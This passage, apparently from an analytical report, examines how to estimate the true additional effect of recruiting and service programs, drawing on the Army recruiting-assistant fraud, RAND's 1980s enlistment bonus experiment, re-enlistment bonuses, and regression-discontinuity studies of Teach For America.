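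The rules barred official recruiters from taking part, since finding recruits was already their job. But recruiters had the names and Social Security numbers of everyone who walked into their offices. The U.S. Senate's *Fraud and Abuse in Army Recruiting Contracts* (2014), the record of a hearing on the program, describes how some passed these details to an assistant, who claimed the payment and gave the recruiter a share. In Texas, a former Guard member was sentenced to four years and nine months in prison for leading a conspiracy that obtained $244,000 this way. Some high school counselors registered students they knew were about to enlist. When asked, the general in charge of the Army's investigators confirmed that people had collected money for students who "were going anyway".

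These payments are an extreme case of relabelling. The Guard did gain soldiers, but the people who collected the money had done nothing to recruit them.

The U.S. Army Audit Agency's *Audit of Recruiting Assistance Programs* (2012) concluded that either the program's controls were not working or recruiting staff had bypassed them. According to The Washington Times (2016), Docupak did not always ask recruits who had referred them. The Army cancelled the program in 2012. By the time of the hearing in February 2014, investigators had identified $29 million in fraudulent payments and were still examining another $66 million. The general thought $50 million was a good estimate of the final total, and said that many of the people under suspicion would turn out to have done nothing wrong. Courts and commanders had dealt with 104 cases, and 16 people were in confinement.

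Senator Claire McCaskill, who chaired the hearing, said the Army had found that all the program's spending was illegal because the payments did not fit any type of bonus that Congress had authorised. Army witnesses said they were still reviewing the Guard's legal authority.

None of this establishes how many people enlisted because of the payments. Investigators asked recruits whether they knew the assistant who had claimed money for them. The answers can expose false claims, but they don't show whether a recruit would have enlisted anyway. If a Guard soldier referred a cousin who had already decided to enlist, the payment followed the program's rules without adding anyone to the Guard.

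Nearly 150,000 people joined through assistants across the Army, and the Guard's shortfall disappeared, results that supporters could cite. The total cost works out to about $3,100 per recruit, which looks very cheap, but that calculation counts every recruit as someone who would not have enlisted without a paid referral. The recession that began in 2008 also made military service more attractive while the program was running, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the payments' effect.

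Even so, the program did not need to change many decisions to be worth its cost. At RAND's figure of $33,200 for each additional recruit through ordinary recruiters, $459 million would have paid for about 13,800 additional recruits. The referral payments matched that if just over 9% of those who joined through assistants would not have enlisted otherwise. The comparison is rough because RAND's figure is for the Army, while most of the referral money went to the part-time Guard, and because it leaves out the cost of the investigations. But a program could lose a tenth of its money to fraud, pay mostly for people who were enlisting anyway, and still be cheaper than using ordinary recruiters. Nobody can tell whether this one was, because the records identify who claimed each recruit but not whether the recruit would have enlisted anyway.

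### The shortfall of 2022–23 and the recovery

The Army fell about 15,000 short of its goal of 60,000 recruits in fiscal year 2022 and missed its goal again in 2023. It met its goals in 2024 and 2025, reaching the 2025 goal about four months early. Some of the apparent recovery came from the Army cutting its goal from 65,000 in 2023 to 55,000 in 2024, before raising it to 61,000 in 2025. But enlistment also grew by more than a third between 2022 and 2025.

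Officials and commentators have credited more recruiters, better pay, a weaker job market, a new preparatory course and the election of Donald Trump. The older estimates suggest the job market played a small part. Unemployment rose from about 3.6% in 2022 to a little over 4% in 2025, an increase of roughly a sixth. Based on the Army studies that Asch reviews, a rise of that size would increase high-quality enlistments by 2% to 7%.

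Pay has a stronger effect in those studies. A 10% rise relative to civilian wages brings in 7% to 11.5% more high-quality recruits. However, a large special pay raise for junior soldiers took effect only in April 2025, when the recovery was well under way, and the Army had already met its 2024 goal before that November's election. Neither the raise nor the election can have started the recovery, though either could have added to the increase in 2025.

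The preparatory course, which opened in 2022, gives applicants who fall just below the Army's academic or body-fat standards up to about three months to meet them before basic training. It supplied around a quarter of recruits in 2024. Most of these people could not have enlisted when they did without the course, so it probably takes in fewer people who would have joined anyway than a bonus does. But some would have studied or lost weight on their own and applied again. The course may also have reduced other enlistments, since in the model above, recruiters who spend time on applicants who are easier to sign have less time for high-quality ones. The Army's net gain could therefore be smaller than the number of graduates.

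The recovery is hard to divide among these causes because most of the changes affected the whole country within about three years. Recruiter numbers differ between districts, so researchers could estimate their contribution with the methods described earlier, though the same doubts about recruiter placement would apply. The course has a minimum test score, so researchers could study its effect with a regression discontinuity. Pay and politics have no obvious comparison group because they changed everywhere at once.

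## The US Army's enlistment bonus experiment

The evidence on enlistment bonuses includes a large randomised trial, unlike most of the evidence on recruiters. From July 1982 to June 1984, the Army offered larger bonuses in randomly chosen parts of the country and kept the existing bonus everywhere else.

### Why Congress ordered a trial

In 1980 only 22% of the men joining the Army for the first time were high-quality recruits. The Army had particular trouble filling combat jobs in the infantry, armor and artillery, and it paid high-quality recruits a $5,000 bonus to enlist in these jobs for four years. In the summer of 1981 the Department of Defense asked Congress to double the maximum bonus to $10,000 and to allow a smaller one for three-year enlistments. The House and Senate disagreed, then compromised on a test of bonuses of $8,000 for four years and $4,000 for three, which they told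 the Secretary of Defense to run. RAND designed the trial, and *The Enlistment Bonus Experiment* (Polich, Dertouzos and Press, 1986) reported the results.

Members of Congress generally presumed that larger bonuses would bring more capable people into the Army. Army managers expected them to raise the total only slightly but to greatly change which jobs recruits chose. The managers thought money for college did more than bonuses to attract people who had not yet decided to enlist. If they were right, raising bonuses would be a poor way to address a general shortage of recruits.

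Neither expert forecasts nor surveys of potential participants had been a reliable guide to such questions. *The Pitfalls of Manpower Experimentation* (Haggstrom, 1975) describes a survey in which Air National Guard recruiters predicted that shorter terms of service would triple enlistments. When selected units offered shorter terms in 1973, they signed people at virtually the same rate as other units. Analysts had inferred from reservists' answers to a 1971 survey that offering $15,000 of life insurance at $3 or $4 a month would raise re-enlistment from 15% to 23%. Haggstrom thought the true effect was negligible at most, since the insurance was not a good deal.

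### The three groups of areas

RAND assigned 66 areas to three groups. Each area was served by one station, where applicants took their medical examination and signed their contracts.

| Share of the country's young people | Bonus for four years | Bonus for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (control) | $5,000 | none |
| 15% | $8,000 | none |
| 15% | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Only high-quality recruits who chose one of the listed combat jobs could get these bonuses, and nobody got one for a two-year term. The two test groups were small because the Army wanted to spend no more than an extra $10 million a year.

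With so few areas, a simple lottery could easily have put most of the high-unemployment ones in the same group. The researchers therefore assigned areas to groups at random but rejected any assignment in which the groups differed too much in past enlistment, unemployment, wages, racial makeup, number of recruiters, quotas or region. They collected 20 acceptable assignments and used the best-balanced one. They then compared each area's enlistments with its total a year or two earlier, adjusting for changes in the local economy, recruiters, quotas and advertising.

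The Army refused to cut bonuses anywhere, so the trial had no group without one and measured only the effect of an extra $3,000, not of the first $5,000. Spread over a four-year term, $3,000 equaled a raise of about 7% in basic pay and allowances. The Army couldn't advertise the new bonuses on network television or in national magazines, because the offer depended on where people lived. It relied instead on mailings to high school seniors and local advertisements, and Polich and colleagues thought a permanent national program might do better.

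### Three effects of a bonus

A larger bonus for infantrymen can add to the infantry in three ways. It may persuade someone to enlist who would have stayed a civilian, which is market expansion. It may persuade a would-be Army mechanic to join the infantry instead. It may also persuade someone to sign for four years rather than two, which gives the Army more years of service from the same person.

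Polich and colleagues illustrate the first two with an invented area that normally signs 100 people for bonus-paying jobs and 300 for other jobs. After the bonus rises, it signs 160 for the bonus-paying jobs and 260 for the others. Enlistment in the bonus-paying jobs has risen 60%, but total enlistment has risen only 5%, from 400 to 420.

To separate the effects in the real data, the researchers estimated how many high-quality people enlisted, what share of them took an eligible job, and what share of those signed for each length of service. The table shows how each changed relative to the control areas.

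| | $8,000 for four years | $8,000 for four years or $4,000 for three |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality enlistments, all Army jobs | +4.1% | +5.0% |
| Share of these entering eligible jobs | +31.7% | +41.5% |
| Share of eligible-job recruits signing for four years | +15.3% | +0.4% |
| Share of eligible-job recruits signing for three years | −28.5% | +87.4% |

The effects multiply. With the $8,000 bonus, the number of four-year contracts in eligible jobs rose by a factor of:

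**1.041 × 1.317 × 1.153 = 1.58**

That is a 58% increase, of which only the first factor represents people new to the Army.

The evidence for that first factor is also the weakest. The 5.0% estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the 4.1% estimate is significant only at the 10% level. This means that if the offer had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero up to one time in ten. The margin of error for the 4.1% estimate runs from slightly below zero to about 9%. The difference between the two estimates is far too small to establish that the second offer attracted more people. The changes in job choice, however, were at least nine times their standard errors, so there is little doubt that they were real.

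The share of recruits signing for four years hardly changed, although some officials had feared that a three-year bonus would draw people away from four-year contracts. Most of the growth in three-year contracts was matched by a fall in two-year ones, which dropped from about 18% of contracts for eligible jobs to 9%. Because of the longer terms, the total years of service that recruits promised rose by 6.1% under the first offer and 8.4% under the second, more than the number of recruits did.

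The researchers also projected what would happen if the Army adopted the new bonuses nationwide. The $8,000 bonus would raise the number of high-quality recruits in eligible jobs from about 13,800 a year to 18,900, a gain of 5,100. Total high-quality enlistment would rise by only about 2,300, because other Army jobs would lose about 2,800 of these recruits. Counting only the gain in eligible jobs would therefore more than double the apparent increase. Percentages would be even more misleading, since high-quality enlistment would rise by 37% in eligible jobs but only 4.1% across the Army.

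Some of the 2,300 may also have come from the other services, whose enlistments Polich and colleagues did not count.

### A second analysis of the same trial

In *Using Skill Channeling Experiments to Identify the Long Term Effects*, Wing and Sullivan (2013) revisited the trial using personnel records on about 470,000 men. To study how military jobs affect people's later lives, they needed to know whether the bonuses had changed who enlisted.

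Wing and Sullivan used difference-in-differences, with the two years before the trial as the baseline. In the $8,000 areas, each station gained about 1.7 high-quality recruits a month, roughly 4% of a base of about 40. In the areas that also offered $4,000 for three years, each station lost about 1.4 a month. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the bonuses had not importantly changed the number of recruits, but acknowledged that their data could easily miss an effect of 4%.

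RAND assumed in its estimates that recruiters kept working equally hard, while Wing and Sullivan's estimates include any easing off once recruiters had met their quotas. By RAND's estimate, such easing off would reduce a potential gain of 4.1% to about 3%. This may explain part of the gap between the two sets of estimates, but it cannot explain why the more generous offer appears to have done worse. With effects this small, chance probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

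The two agree on job choice. Wing and Sullivan found that the share of high-quality recruits taking an eligible job rose by about 7 percentage points, from a base of around 20%, and that low-quality recruits, who could not get the bonus, did not change their choices.

The personnel records also show that a before-and-after comparison would have badly misled the Army. Between the two periods, the share of high-quality recruits rose from about 30% to 42% in the areas with larger bonuses, and by almost the same amount in the control areas.

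### Paying people who would have joined anyway

Bonuses are an expensive way to add recruits because the Army can't tell which applicants need them. Suppose 100 people a year enlist with a $5,000 bonus, at a cost of $500,000. If the Army raises the bonus to $8,000 for everyone and 4.1 more people join, it pays 104.1 people a total of $832,800. That is an extra $332,800, or about $81,000 for each added recruit. Of that, $8,000 goes to the new recruit and $73,000 goes to people who would have enlisted for $5,000.

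The general formula is:

**cost per additional recruit = new bonus + (increase in bonus ÷ growth in recruits)**

Growth in this formula is a fraction, so 4.1% is 0.041. Because the formula divides by growth, a small error in estimating it can change the cost greatly. If enlistment had grown by 2% instead of 4.1%, each additional recruit would have cost $158,000.

The real bonus cost much less than this because most recruits did not qualify for it. Only about 21% of high-quality recruits took an eligible job for four years. In an average area that came to 15.5 people a month, and an extra $3,000 for each cost $46,500. The area gained about 2.8 recruits in return, at a cost that Polich and colleagues rounded to $16,000 each. The Army paid between five and six people for every one it gained, compared with about 25 in the example above.

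But that figure is too low, as they point out in a footnote, because it ignores people who switched jobs. Someone who would have been a mechanic without a bonus but joins the infantry instead costs the Army the full $8,000, not just the $3,000 increase. A fuller calculation uses the national projections, in which spending on these bonuses rises from about $49 million a year to $125 million. Dividing the increase of roughly $75 million by 2,300 additional recruits gives about $33,000 each. The same calculation for the offer that included three-year contracts gives about $30,000.

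Most of the extra money would go to people who had not previously qualified. Roughly 9,900 recruits would have earned the $5,000 bonus anyway, and raising their bonuses to $8,000 would cost about $30 million. Paying the full $8,000 to about 5,700 others would cost about $46 million. At most 2,300 of those 5,700 would be new to the Army, so most would be people who had changed their job or signed for longer.

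Even $33,000 is a rough estimate, because Polich and colleagues could not price several items, which they list in a note on costs. Some of the people who switched gave up a smaller bonus in another job, which saved the Army money. Others moved into jobs that also offered college money, which could cost the Army a lot later. And if people who enlist for cash are more likely to drop out, the Army would pay more for each soldier it kept.

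Cost per additional recruit is also an unfair measure of the bonus, because the Army wanted to fill its combat jobs and lengthen terms of service too. A bonus limited to certain jobs is mainly a way to direct recruits into those jobs. The extra bonus money came to between $5,000 and $7,000 for each additional year of service promised. Advertising and recruiters were far cheaper ways to add people, but nobody had tested whether they could fill the infantry.

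### Other trials of enlistment incentives

The services had earlier tried incentives other than cash. In *The Multiple Option Recruiting Experiment*, Haggstrom, Blaschke and colleagues (1981) analysed a trial that began in January 1979 and was aimed mainly at high-quality men for hard-to-fill jobs. The trial offered a two-year term, more generous college benefits, and a choice between active duty and the reserves after initial training. None of these drew a sizable response, and only the choice between active duty and the reserves showed promise for combat jobs. The researchers warned that short terms and college benefits might harm the services in the long run, because fewer people stay on after their first term.

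A second trial of college benefits, in 1981, offered larger benefits to Army recruits in hard-to-fill jobs, and high-quality enlistments rose by 9%. The Army adopted the plan nationwide as the Army College Fund. So college benefits can attract recruits, even though the response in 1979 was weak. The 1979 trial provides little evidence about bonuses because it didn't include a cash payment.

From July 1989 to September 1990, the Army tried extending the College Fund to people who signed up for only two years of active duty in certain noncombat jobs, provided they then spent two years in the reserves. Buddin estimated in *Enlistment Effects of the 2+2+4 Recruiting Experiment* that this raised high-quality enlistment among men by about 3%. Only about 25% to 30% of the men who took the offer would not otherwise have joined the Army, so counting everyone who signed up under the program would have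 overstated its effect by a factor of three or four.

Buddin's trial randomly assigned some areas to have the program and others to go without it. In one group of areas, a computer also randomly chose which applicants were eligible. Among those applicants, eligibility raised the number of contracts by about 1.5%, although the margin of error included zero. The comparison between areas found an increase of about 3%. Buddin attributes the difference to people who applied only because of the program, an effect that comparing applicants with each other does not capture.

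The effects in the three later trials were roughly in proportion to how many jobs each incentive covered.

| Incentive | Share of Army training places covered | Rise in high-quality enlistment |
|---|---|---|
| College benefits (1981) | 57% | 9% |
| $8,000 or $4,000 bonus (1982–84) | 30% | 5% |
| College benefits for two-year terms (1989–90) | 20% | 3% |

Buddin cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the trials took place in different years and covered different jobs. But the pattern makes sense, since someone who would never accept a combat job has no reason to respond to a bonus offered only for combat jobs.

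### The bonuses of 2004–08

Two decades later the Army raised its bonuses on a much larger scale. Asch, Heaton and colleagues (2010), in *Do Bonuses Affect Enlistment and Reenlistment?*, report that the share of Army recruits receiving a bonus rose from about 40% in 2004 to 70% in 2008, while their average bonus rose from $5,600 to $18,000. They estimate that this increase added 26,700 high-quality recruits over the period, a rise of 25%, which is about six times the effect of the $8,000 bonus in the 1980s.

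Much of the difference comes from the amount of money. Adopting the $8,000 bonus nationwide in the 1980s would have raised the average bonus per high-quality recruit, including those who got nothing, by about $1,250, or roughly $2,700 in 2008 dollars. Between 2004 and 2008, the average bonus across all Army recruits rose by $9,000, more than three times as much. If enlistment rises in proportion to the money, the trial's 4.1% increase would become about 14%.

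That is still well below 25%, but the trial's margin of error is wide enough to account for the difference. The same scaling would give about 30% if the trial's effect were 9%, the top of its range. The later bonuses also covered many more kinds of job, so they could appeal to people who did not want to fight.

The later estimate could instead be too high. It comes from a statistical model of ordinary records, without random assignment. The Army was raising bonuses while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were discouraging people from enlisting, so the researchers had to estimate both effects from the same years. If they overestimated how much the wars reduced enlistment, they would also have overestimated how much the bonuses increased it. Underestimating the wars' effect would have made the bonuses look less effective than they were.

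The estimated cost of each additional recruit was about $45,000, while the average bonus in 2008 was $18,000. This suggests that well over half of that cost still went to people who would have enlisted anyway.

### Bonuses for staying

The Army also pays soldiers to re-enlist when their contracts end, and here too most of the money goes to people who did not need persuading. Asch and colleagues estimated that without re-enlistment bonuses in 2007, the share of soldiers staying after their first term would have fallen from 39% to 35%. On those figures, about nine in ten of those who re-enlisted would have done so anyway.

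Patterson, Petkun and Skimmyhorn (2025), in *Bonuses, Buy-outs, and Worker Sorting in the Public Sector*, used Army records on contracts ending between 1997 and 2015 to study which soldiers change their minds in response to bonuses. The Army sets these bonuses by job, rank, years of service and a few special skills, and revises them often, but it does not offer more to more able soldiers. The researchers could therefore compare how soldiers of different ability responded to the same offer.

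A $10,000 bonus raised the chance of re-enlisting by 2.1 percentage points on average, and by more than 2.8 points for soldiers who had scored 10 points below average on the aptitude test. It had almost no effect on the top fifth of scorers or on the fifth who had been promoted fastest. Patterson and colleagues suggest this may be because more able soldiers care more about the service itself, are more patient about money, or have more savings.

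This finding is about soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist, who already know what the work is like, unlike civilians considering a first contract. We can't tell from the 1980s bonus experiment whether enlistment bonuses have the same drawback, partly because the Army offered them only to people who scored in the upper half on the test. Wing and Sullivan found that average test scores were the same in all three groups of areas, but a 4% increase in recruits could hardly have changed the average. Even if every additional recruit had scored 10 points below the rest, the average would have fallen by less than half a point.

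## Teach For America's admission cut-off and later careers

An enlistment bonus pays people to sign a contract. TFA asks for a two-year commitment, but wants many corps members to keep working to improve education afterwards. In 2010 more than 46,000 people applied for just over 4,000 places. Because so many applicants never served, researchers can estimate what corps members would have done without the program, provided they can find a fair comparison group.

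### Comparisons with people who chose not to join

The most obvious comparison group is people who declined TFA's offer. McAdam and Brandt, in *Assessing the Effects of Voluntary Youth Service* (2009), surveyed applicants accepted between 1993 and 1998. The sample included 1,538 people who had completed the program, 324 who had dropped out and 634 who had declined, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Gauging the dedication of teacher corps grads* (2010). The response rate was nearly 45%.

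Those who completed the program held stronger civic attitudes than the other two groups, but they voted less, gave less to charity and took less part in civic life. The voting gap was small. According to the Fordham Institute's review of the study, also titled *Assessing the Effects of Voluntary Youth Service*, 89% of those who completed the program said they had voted in the last presidential election, compared with 92% for the three groups together. They were also less likely to work in "prosocial" jobs, according to the summary of the finding in *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout* (Mo, Holbein and Elder, 2022). McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, suggested burnout and disillusionment with TFA's approach as possible reasons.

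This evidence is consistent with TFA even pushing people away from public service, but people's reasons for declining TFA may also have shaped their careers. Some may have been determined to teach for life and chosen a full teacher-training course instead, which would make TFA look harmful. Others may have left for consulting firms, which would make it look more effective than it was. The survey cannot show which group was larger.

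A study of AmeriCorps has a similar problem. AmeriCorps is a US government program that supports people doing community service, often full-time for a year. The Corporation for National and Community Service's *Still Serving* (2008) compared 1,717 people who joined the program's main branch in 1999–2000 with 1,524 people who had phoned an information line about AmeriCorps at about the same time but had not enrolled. Eight years later, 46% of the members and 33% of the callers worked in education, social work, government or similar fields, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni of National Service Program Continue to Get Involved in Volunteering*. AmeriCorps had earlier reported a gap of seven percentage points in public service careers.

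If the comparison is fair, 33 of every 46 alumni in these fields would have worked in them anyway. But phoning for information takes a few minutes, while joining means giving up a year for a modest living allowance, so the people who joined were probably keener on such work from the start. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing members with callers who had similar propensity scores, which are estimates of how likely each person was to join, based on their background and stated motives. This can remove differences that a questionnaire records, such as earlier volunteering, but not a private determination to become a social worker.

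For a smaller residential branch of AmeriCorps, the researchers had a better comparison group, made up of people who had applied and met the requirements but did not join. Some had missed out only because places were limited, but others had turned down an invitation, so the comparison was still partly between people who chose to join and people who chose something else.

### The 2007 interview score

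In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2015) used TFA's admissions files to find applicants who had narrowly missed admission. Promising applicants attended an interview day, where they taught a sample lesson, joined a group discussion, completed a written exercise and had a personal interview. Interviewers scored them on seven qualities, including perseverance, critical thinking and commitment to TFA's mission. From 2007, TFA combined these scores into a weighted average meant to predict how well each applicant would teach.

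TFA kept the weights secret and set no pass mark. Staff used the score as a guide and admitted people until they had filled a fixed number of places. Interviewers gave their scores months before TFA knew how many places it would have, so they could hardly have raised a favourite's score just enough to clear the cut-off. Dobbie and Fryer also found no unusual cluster of applicants just above the cut-off, which such manipulation would have produced.

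There was no official cut-off, so the researchers had to estimate it. They tried every possible cut-off in steps of 0.0001 of a point and kept the one that best predicted which applicants TFA had selected. Cut-offs close to it gave very similar results.

The score strongly affected decisions near the line but did not settle them, because staff reviewed those applications a second time. About 20% of the people TFA selected turned down the offer. Dobbie and Fryer (2011) reported in an earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, that about 35% of applicants just below the line served, compared with about 65% of those just above. The published version counts only people who completed both years and puts the difference at 35.5 percentage points. This method is called a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity because crossing the line changes the chance that someone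 takes part but does not determine whether they do.

The researchers surveyed the applicants between April 2010 and May 2011, when those who had applied in 2007 and served were one to two years past the end of their commitment. The survey had 87 questions and took about half an hour. Everyone who completed it could win $5,000 in a draw.

### From a jump at the cut-off to an effect of serving

Dobbie and Fryer looked at how the share of applicants later working in education varied with interview score. They fitted one curve to the applicants below the admission cut-off and another to those above it. At the cut-off, the curve for those above was 15.4 percentage points higher.

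That jump understates the effect of TFA on a person who serves, because many people just above the line didn't serve and many just below it did. To correct for this, the researchers divided the jump in employment by the jump in service:

**effect of serving = 15.4 ÷ 35.5 = 0.43**

A group of 1,000 applicants just above the admission cut-off would include 355 more people who completed TFA, and 154 more who later work in education, than a group of 1,000 just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the extra 154 must come from the extra 355, which is 43%. The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 43.3 percentage points.

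The table gives the results for the 2007 applicants. The ranges in the last column are 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Jump at the cut-off (points) | Effect of serving (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by TFA | 42.1 | – | – |
| Completed two years | 35.5 | – | – |
| Working in education | 15.4 | 43.3 | 17 to 69 |
| Working in a K–12 school | 13.0 | 36.5 | 11 to 62 |
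| Interested in working in education in future | 5.8 | 15.5 | −12 to 43 |

Fewer people answered the question about future interest, so the researchers divided that jump by a slightly different number.

The division assumes that crossing the line affected careers only through completing the program. This is not quite certain, because some people who began teaching with TFA quit before finishing the two years and may have stayed in education. The calculation counts any effect on their careers as an effect on the people who finished. Dividing by the jump in selection instead avoids this problem and gives an effect of about 37 points for each offer TFA made. That figure may be more useful to an organisation deciding how many offers to make.

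According to the 2011 version, "education" here includes anyone employed by a primary or secondary school, in any role, and anyone working for a nonprofit that focuses on school-age education. TFA is such a nonprofit, so alumni who joined its staff would count. University employees and government officials are not counted, even if they work on school policy. The estimate for schools alone is about seven points lower, but it also includes principals and administrators. Neither figure is therefore the number of additional classroom teachers.

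### How many would have worked in education anyway

Expressing the result in terms of p1 and p0 requires the share of marginal corps members who would have worked in education without TFA. Dobbie and Fryer show the share employed in education just below the cut-off only on a graph, and it would be too high an estimate because about a third of the people just below the cut-off served in TFA anyway. If they were as likely to stay in education as other alumni, they alone would add about 22 percentage points to that share.

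The averages for all respondents can be used to estimate roughly how many alumni would have worked in education without TFA. Among alumni, 62.2% worked in education and 51.7% worked in a school, compared with 24.3% and 19.3% of applicants who had not completed TFA. If alumni near the cut-off resembled alumni in general, about 62% of them worked in education (p1). Subtracting the estimated effect of 43 percentage points leaves about 19% who would have done so without TFA (p0). Roughly three in ten of the alumni working in education would then have been there anyway, and counting them as people TFA added to the field would overstate its effect.

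The simple gap between alumni and everyone else is 38 points, close to the estimate from the cut-off. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore have given much the same answer in this case, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

Dobbie and Fryer write that the "vast majority" of applicants would never have gone into teaching without TFA, but they cite no source for this. Their survey offers some support, since only about one in five people who did not complete the program worked in a school when they answered. But the survey recorded their current employer, so someone who had taught for two years and then left would not count. Mo and colleagues found that over a third of finalists who applied from 2007 onwards but did not take part went on to work in the education sector. That is consistent with most applicants needing TFA to become teachers, but "vast majority" is too strong.

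These figures also suggest that TFA's effect on entering the profession was larger than its effect a year or two later. Everyone who completed the program had taught for two years. If a fifth to a third of them would have worked in education then anyway, the program brought in roughly 65 to 80 additional people for every 100 who finished. By the time of the survey, the gain had fallen to about 43 per 100. The earlier estimate is much less reliable because it compares the people who served with all the applicants who did not.

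### Whether alumni wanted to stay

Serving had no statistically significant effect on whether people said they were interested in working in education in future. But this estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or about as large as the 43-point effect on where they actually worked.

The findings may also be largely consistent. About half of the applicants who did not complete TFA were interested in a future in education, twice the share who worked in it. Nearly nine in ten respondents in both groups preferred teaching in a city school to a finance job at the same salary. Since many applicants already liked the idea of teaching, TFA may have made a bigger difference by getting them a job and a route to certification than by changing what they wanted. Alumni may simply have stayed in work they had started.

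If so, the effect might fade as alumni move on to law school or other plans they had postponed. Dobbie and Fryer tried to check this using people who applied between 2003 and 2006, some of whom had finished about five years before the survey. In those years TFA admitted applicants who met any of six combinations of minimum scores, rather than using a single score. One combination, for example, required top marks for perseverance and organisational ability and acceptable marks elsewhere. Dobbie and Fryer compared applicants who met at least one combination with those who met none, after adjusting for each individual score. This comparison works only if meeting a combination affected people's careers solely through TFA.

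In every older group, applicants who qualified for admission still scored significantly higher on a later index of involvement in education. The index combines employment with attitudes, such as a preference for city schools, so it is weaker evidence about careers than the employment figures for 2007. Qualified applicants from these years were also about ten percentage points more likely to answer the survey, which could have produced part of the difference.

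### Who answered the survey

Only 31.2% of the 2007 applicants responded. The rate was 39.8% among alumni and 26.6% among non-alumni, even though the researchers telephoned non-alumni who ignored their emails. A low response rate does not bias the estimate if the same kinds of people reply on both sides of the cut-off. But if rejected applicants who had become teachers were especially willing to complete a long questionnaire about education, the survey would overstate p0 and understate TFA's effect. Alumni who had left education might also have ignored the questionnaire, which would overstate the effect.

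Dobbie and Fryer found no jump in the response rate at the cut-off, although the margin of error allows for a jump of about five percentage points in either direction. Respondents just above the cut-off were no more likely to be male, white or Asian, or from a low-income family than those just below. They had slightly lower college grades and higher critical-thinking scores, but with so many characteristics compared, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

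These checks cannot show what work the 69% who did not respond went on to do. In the 2011 version, the researchers acknowledged that under the most extreme assumptions about nonrespondents, the true effect could be either negative or positive. In the published paper, they replaced that sentence with a statement that they could not rule out unobserved differences among respondents. The extreme assumptions are unlikely to hold. For a true effect of zero to appear as 43 points, people's careers would have to be strongly linked to their willingness to reply, and that link would have to change sharply at a cut-off the applicants didn't know about.

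The estimate changed little between versions. In 2011 it was 47.5 points for education and 35.5 for schools, with wider margins of error. The 2011 estimates for the broader index were less stable. All were positive, but they ranged from about 1.1 to 4.3 standard deviations depending on the type of curve and how far from the cut-off the data extended. This is a reason to trust the direction of the career result more than the exact figure.

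### Which people the estimate covers

As with any regression discontinuity, the result applies only to applicants near the cut-off. It does not cover people TFA rejected before the interview or the highest scorers, whom TFA almost always admitted.

Even near the cut-off, the effect may have differed by race and ethnicity. On the index of involvement in education, the estimated effect for white and Asian applicants was about twice that for black and Hispanic applicants, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is possibly because more of the black and Hispanic applicants would have gone into education without TFA. But the sample included only 271 black and Hispanic applicants, and the estimate for them alone was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

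The comparison is also between each applicant's career with TFA and the same person's career without it. Critics of TFA often compare corps members with other teachers instead, and point out that corps members leave teaching sooner. Even so, TFA can add people to the profession. Suppose half of corps members leave within three years, compared with a quarter of other new teachers. TFA has still added teachers if most of the corps members who stayed would otherwise have become lawyers.

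Like the critics, RAND's *Teaching and Leading* (2023) compares TFA teachers with other teachers. It covers the effectiveness, retention and careers of teachers hired in Indianapolis during the same period. The comparison is useful to a school district choosing between job applicants. But everyone in the study had already become a teacher, so it can't show how many of the TFA teachers would have done so without TFA.

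### Campus recruiting and displacement

Everyone in the cut-off study had already applied to TFA and reached the final interview, so the estimate measures the effect of serving and leaves out any effect of campus recruiting. That effect could be large, since 12% of all seniors at Ivy League universities applied in 2010. For example, a student might first think about teaching because of a TFA talk, apply, narrowly miss a place and join another teaching program. TFA has changed that student's career, but the study counts the student as someone who would have taught anyway, which lowers the estimated effect of serving.

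Rejection could push the estimate the other way. An applicant whom TFA turns down may conclude that they would be a poor teacher and give up on the idea. Without TFA, the same person might have trained at a university and taught for years. Because the study compares admitted applicants with rejected ones, such discouragement would raise the estimated effect of admission.

TFA filled a fixed number of places each year, so moving one applicant above the cut-off would have pushed another below it. The 43-point effect is a gain for education as a whole only if TFA adds a place. If staff give an existing place to a different person, the total changes only to the extent that the program affects the two people differently.

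Because of displacement, an extra place might still not mean an extra teacher. The survey does not cover who would otherwise have filled the corps members' posts, which might have gone to qualified local teachers or to long-term substitutes. The Hechinger Report noted that other fast routes into teaching had sharply increased the supply of teachers, and suggested that this had made TFA less important as a source of teachers who meet states' basic criteria. The increased supply would also make displacement more likely, because more people could take a post that TFA left empty.

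If the displacement rate were 50%, the value assumed for a medium case in the British guidance, 100 additional corps members near the cut-off would mean about 22 more people working in education a year or two after their service. At 75%, the increase would be about 11. These figures are illustrations, since the study does not show which rate is right.

### Later studies using the same cut-off

Because TFA kept using an admission score after 2007, later researchers could study far more people. Mo and Conn invited all 120,329 finalists from 2007 to 2015 to take a survey, mainly about their beliefs on inequality and education, and about 27% responded. Education Next's *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education* reports that participants were more optimistic than nonparticipants that the country can overcome unequal schooling.

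Mo and colleagues then matched respondents to official voting records, which left 28,662 potential voters. Before applying, people just above and just below the cut-off had voted at almost identical rates. Two or more years later, those just above it were 5.7 to 8.6 percentage points more likely to vote, depending on the matching method. Mo and colleagues divided this difference by the jump in participation at the cut-off, as Dobbie and Fryer did for careers, and estimated that the program raised voting by 30 to 42 percentage points among those who took part.

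Earlier comparisons had suggested the opposite. McAdam and Brandt found that people who completed TFA voted less than those who declined or dropped out. In the AmeriCorps study, 73% of members in the main branch voted in the 2006 midterm elections, compared with 80% of the people who had phoned for information. The cohorts and elections differ, and the older studies relied on self-reported voting. Still, the contrast suggests that the wrong comparison group can reverse a finding as well as exaggerate it.

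The estimated effect on voting was 5.7 points for everyone above the cut-off and 30.1 points for participants, which implies that crossing the cut-off raised participation by only about 19 points, roughly half the jump in 2007. A smaller jump makes estimates for participants less precise, because the effect for everyone above the cut-off is divided by it. Even so, a sample of this size would allow a more precise estimate for careers than the 2007 data. If outcomes varied about as much as in 2007, the margin of error would fall from about 26 points either way to about 13. Mo and colleagues, however, examined nonparticipants' jobs only to check whether those jobs might have discouraged them from voting.

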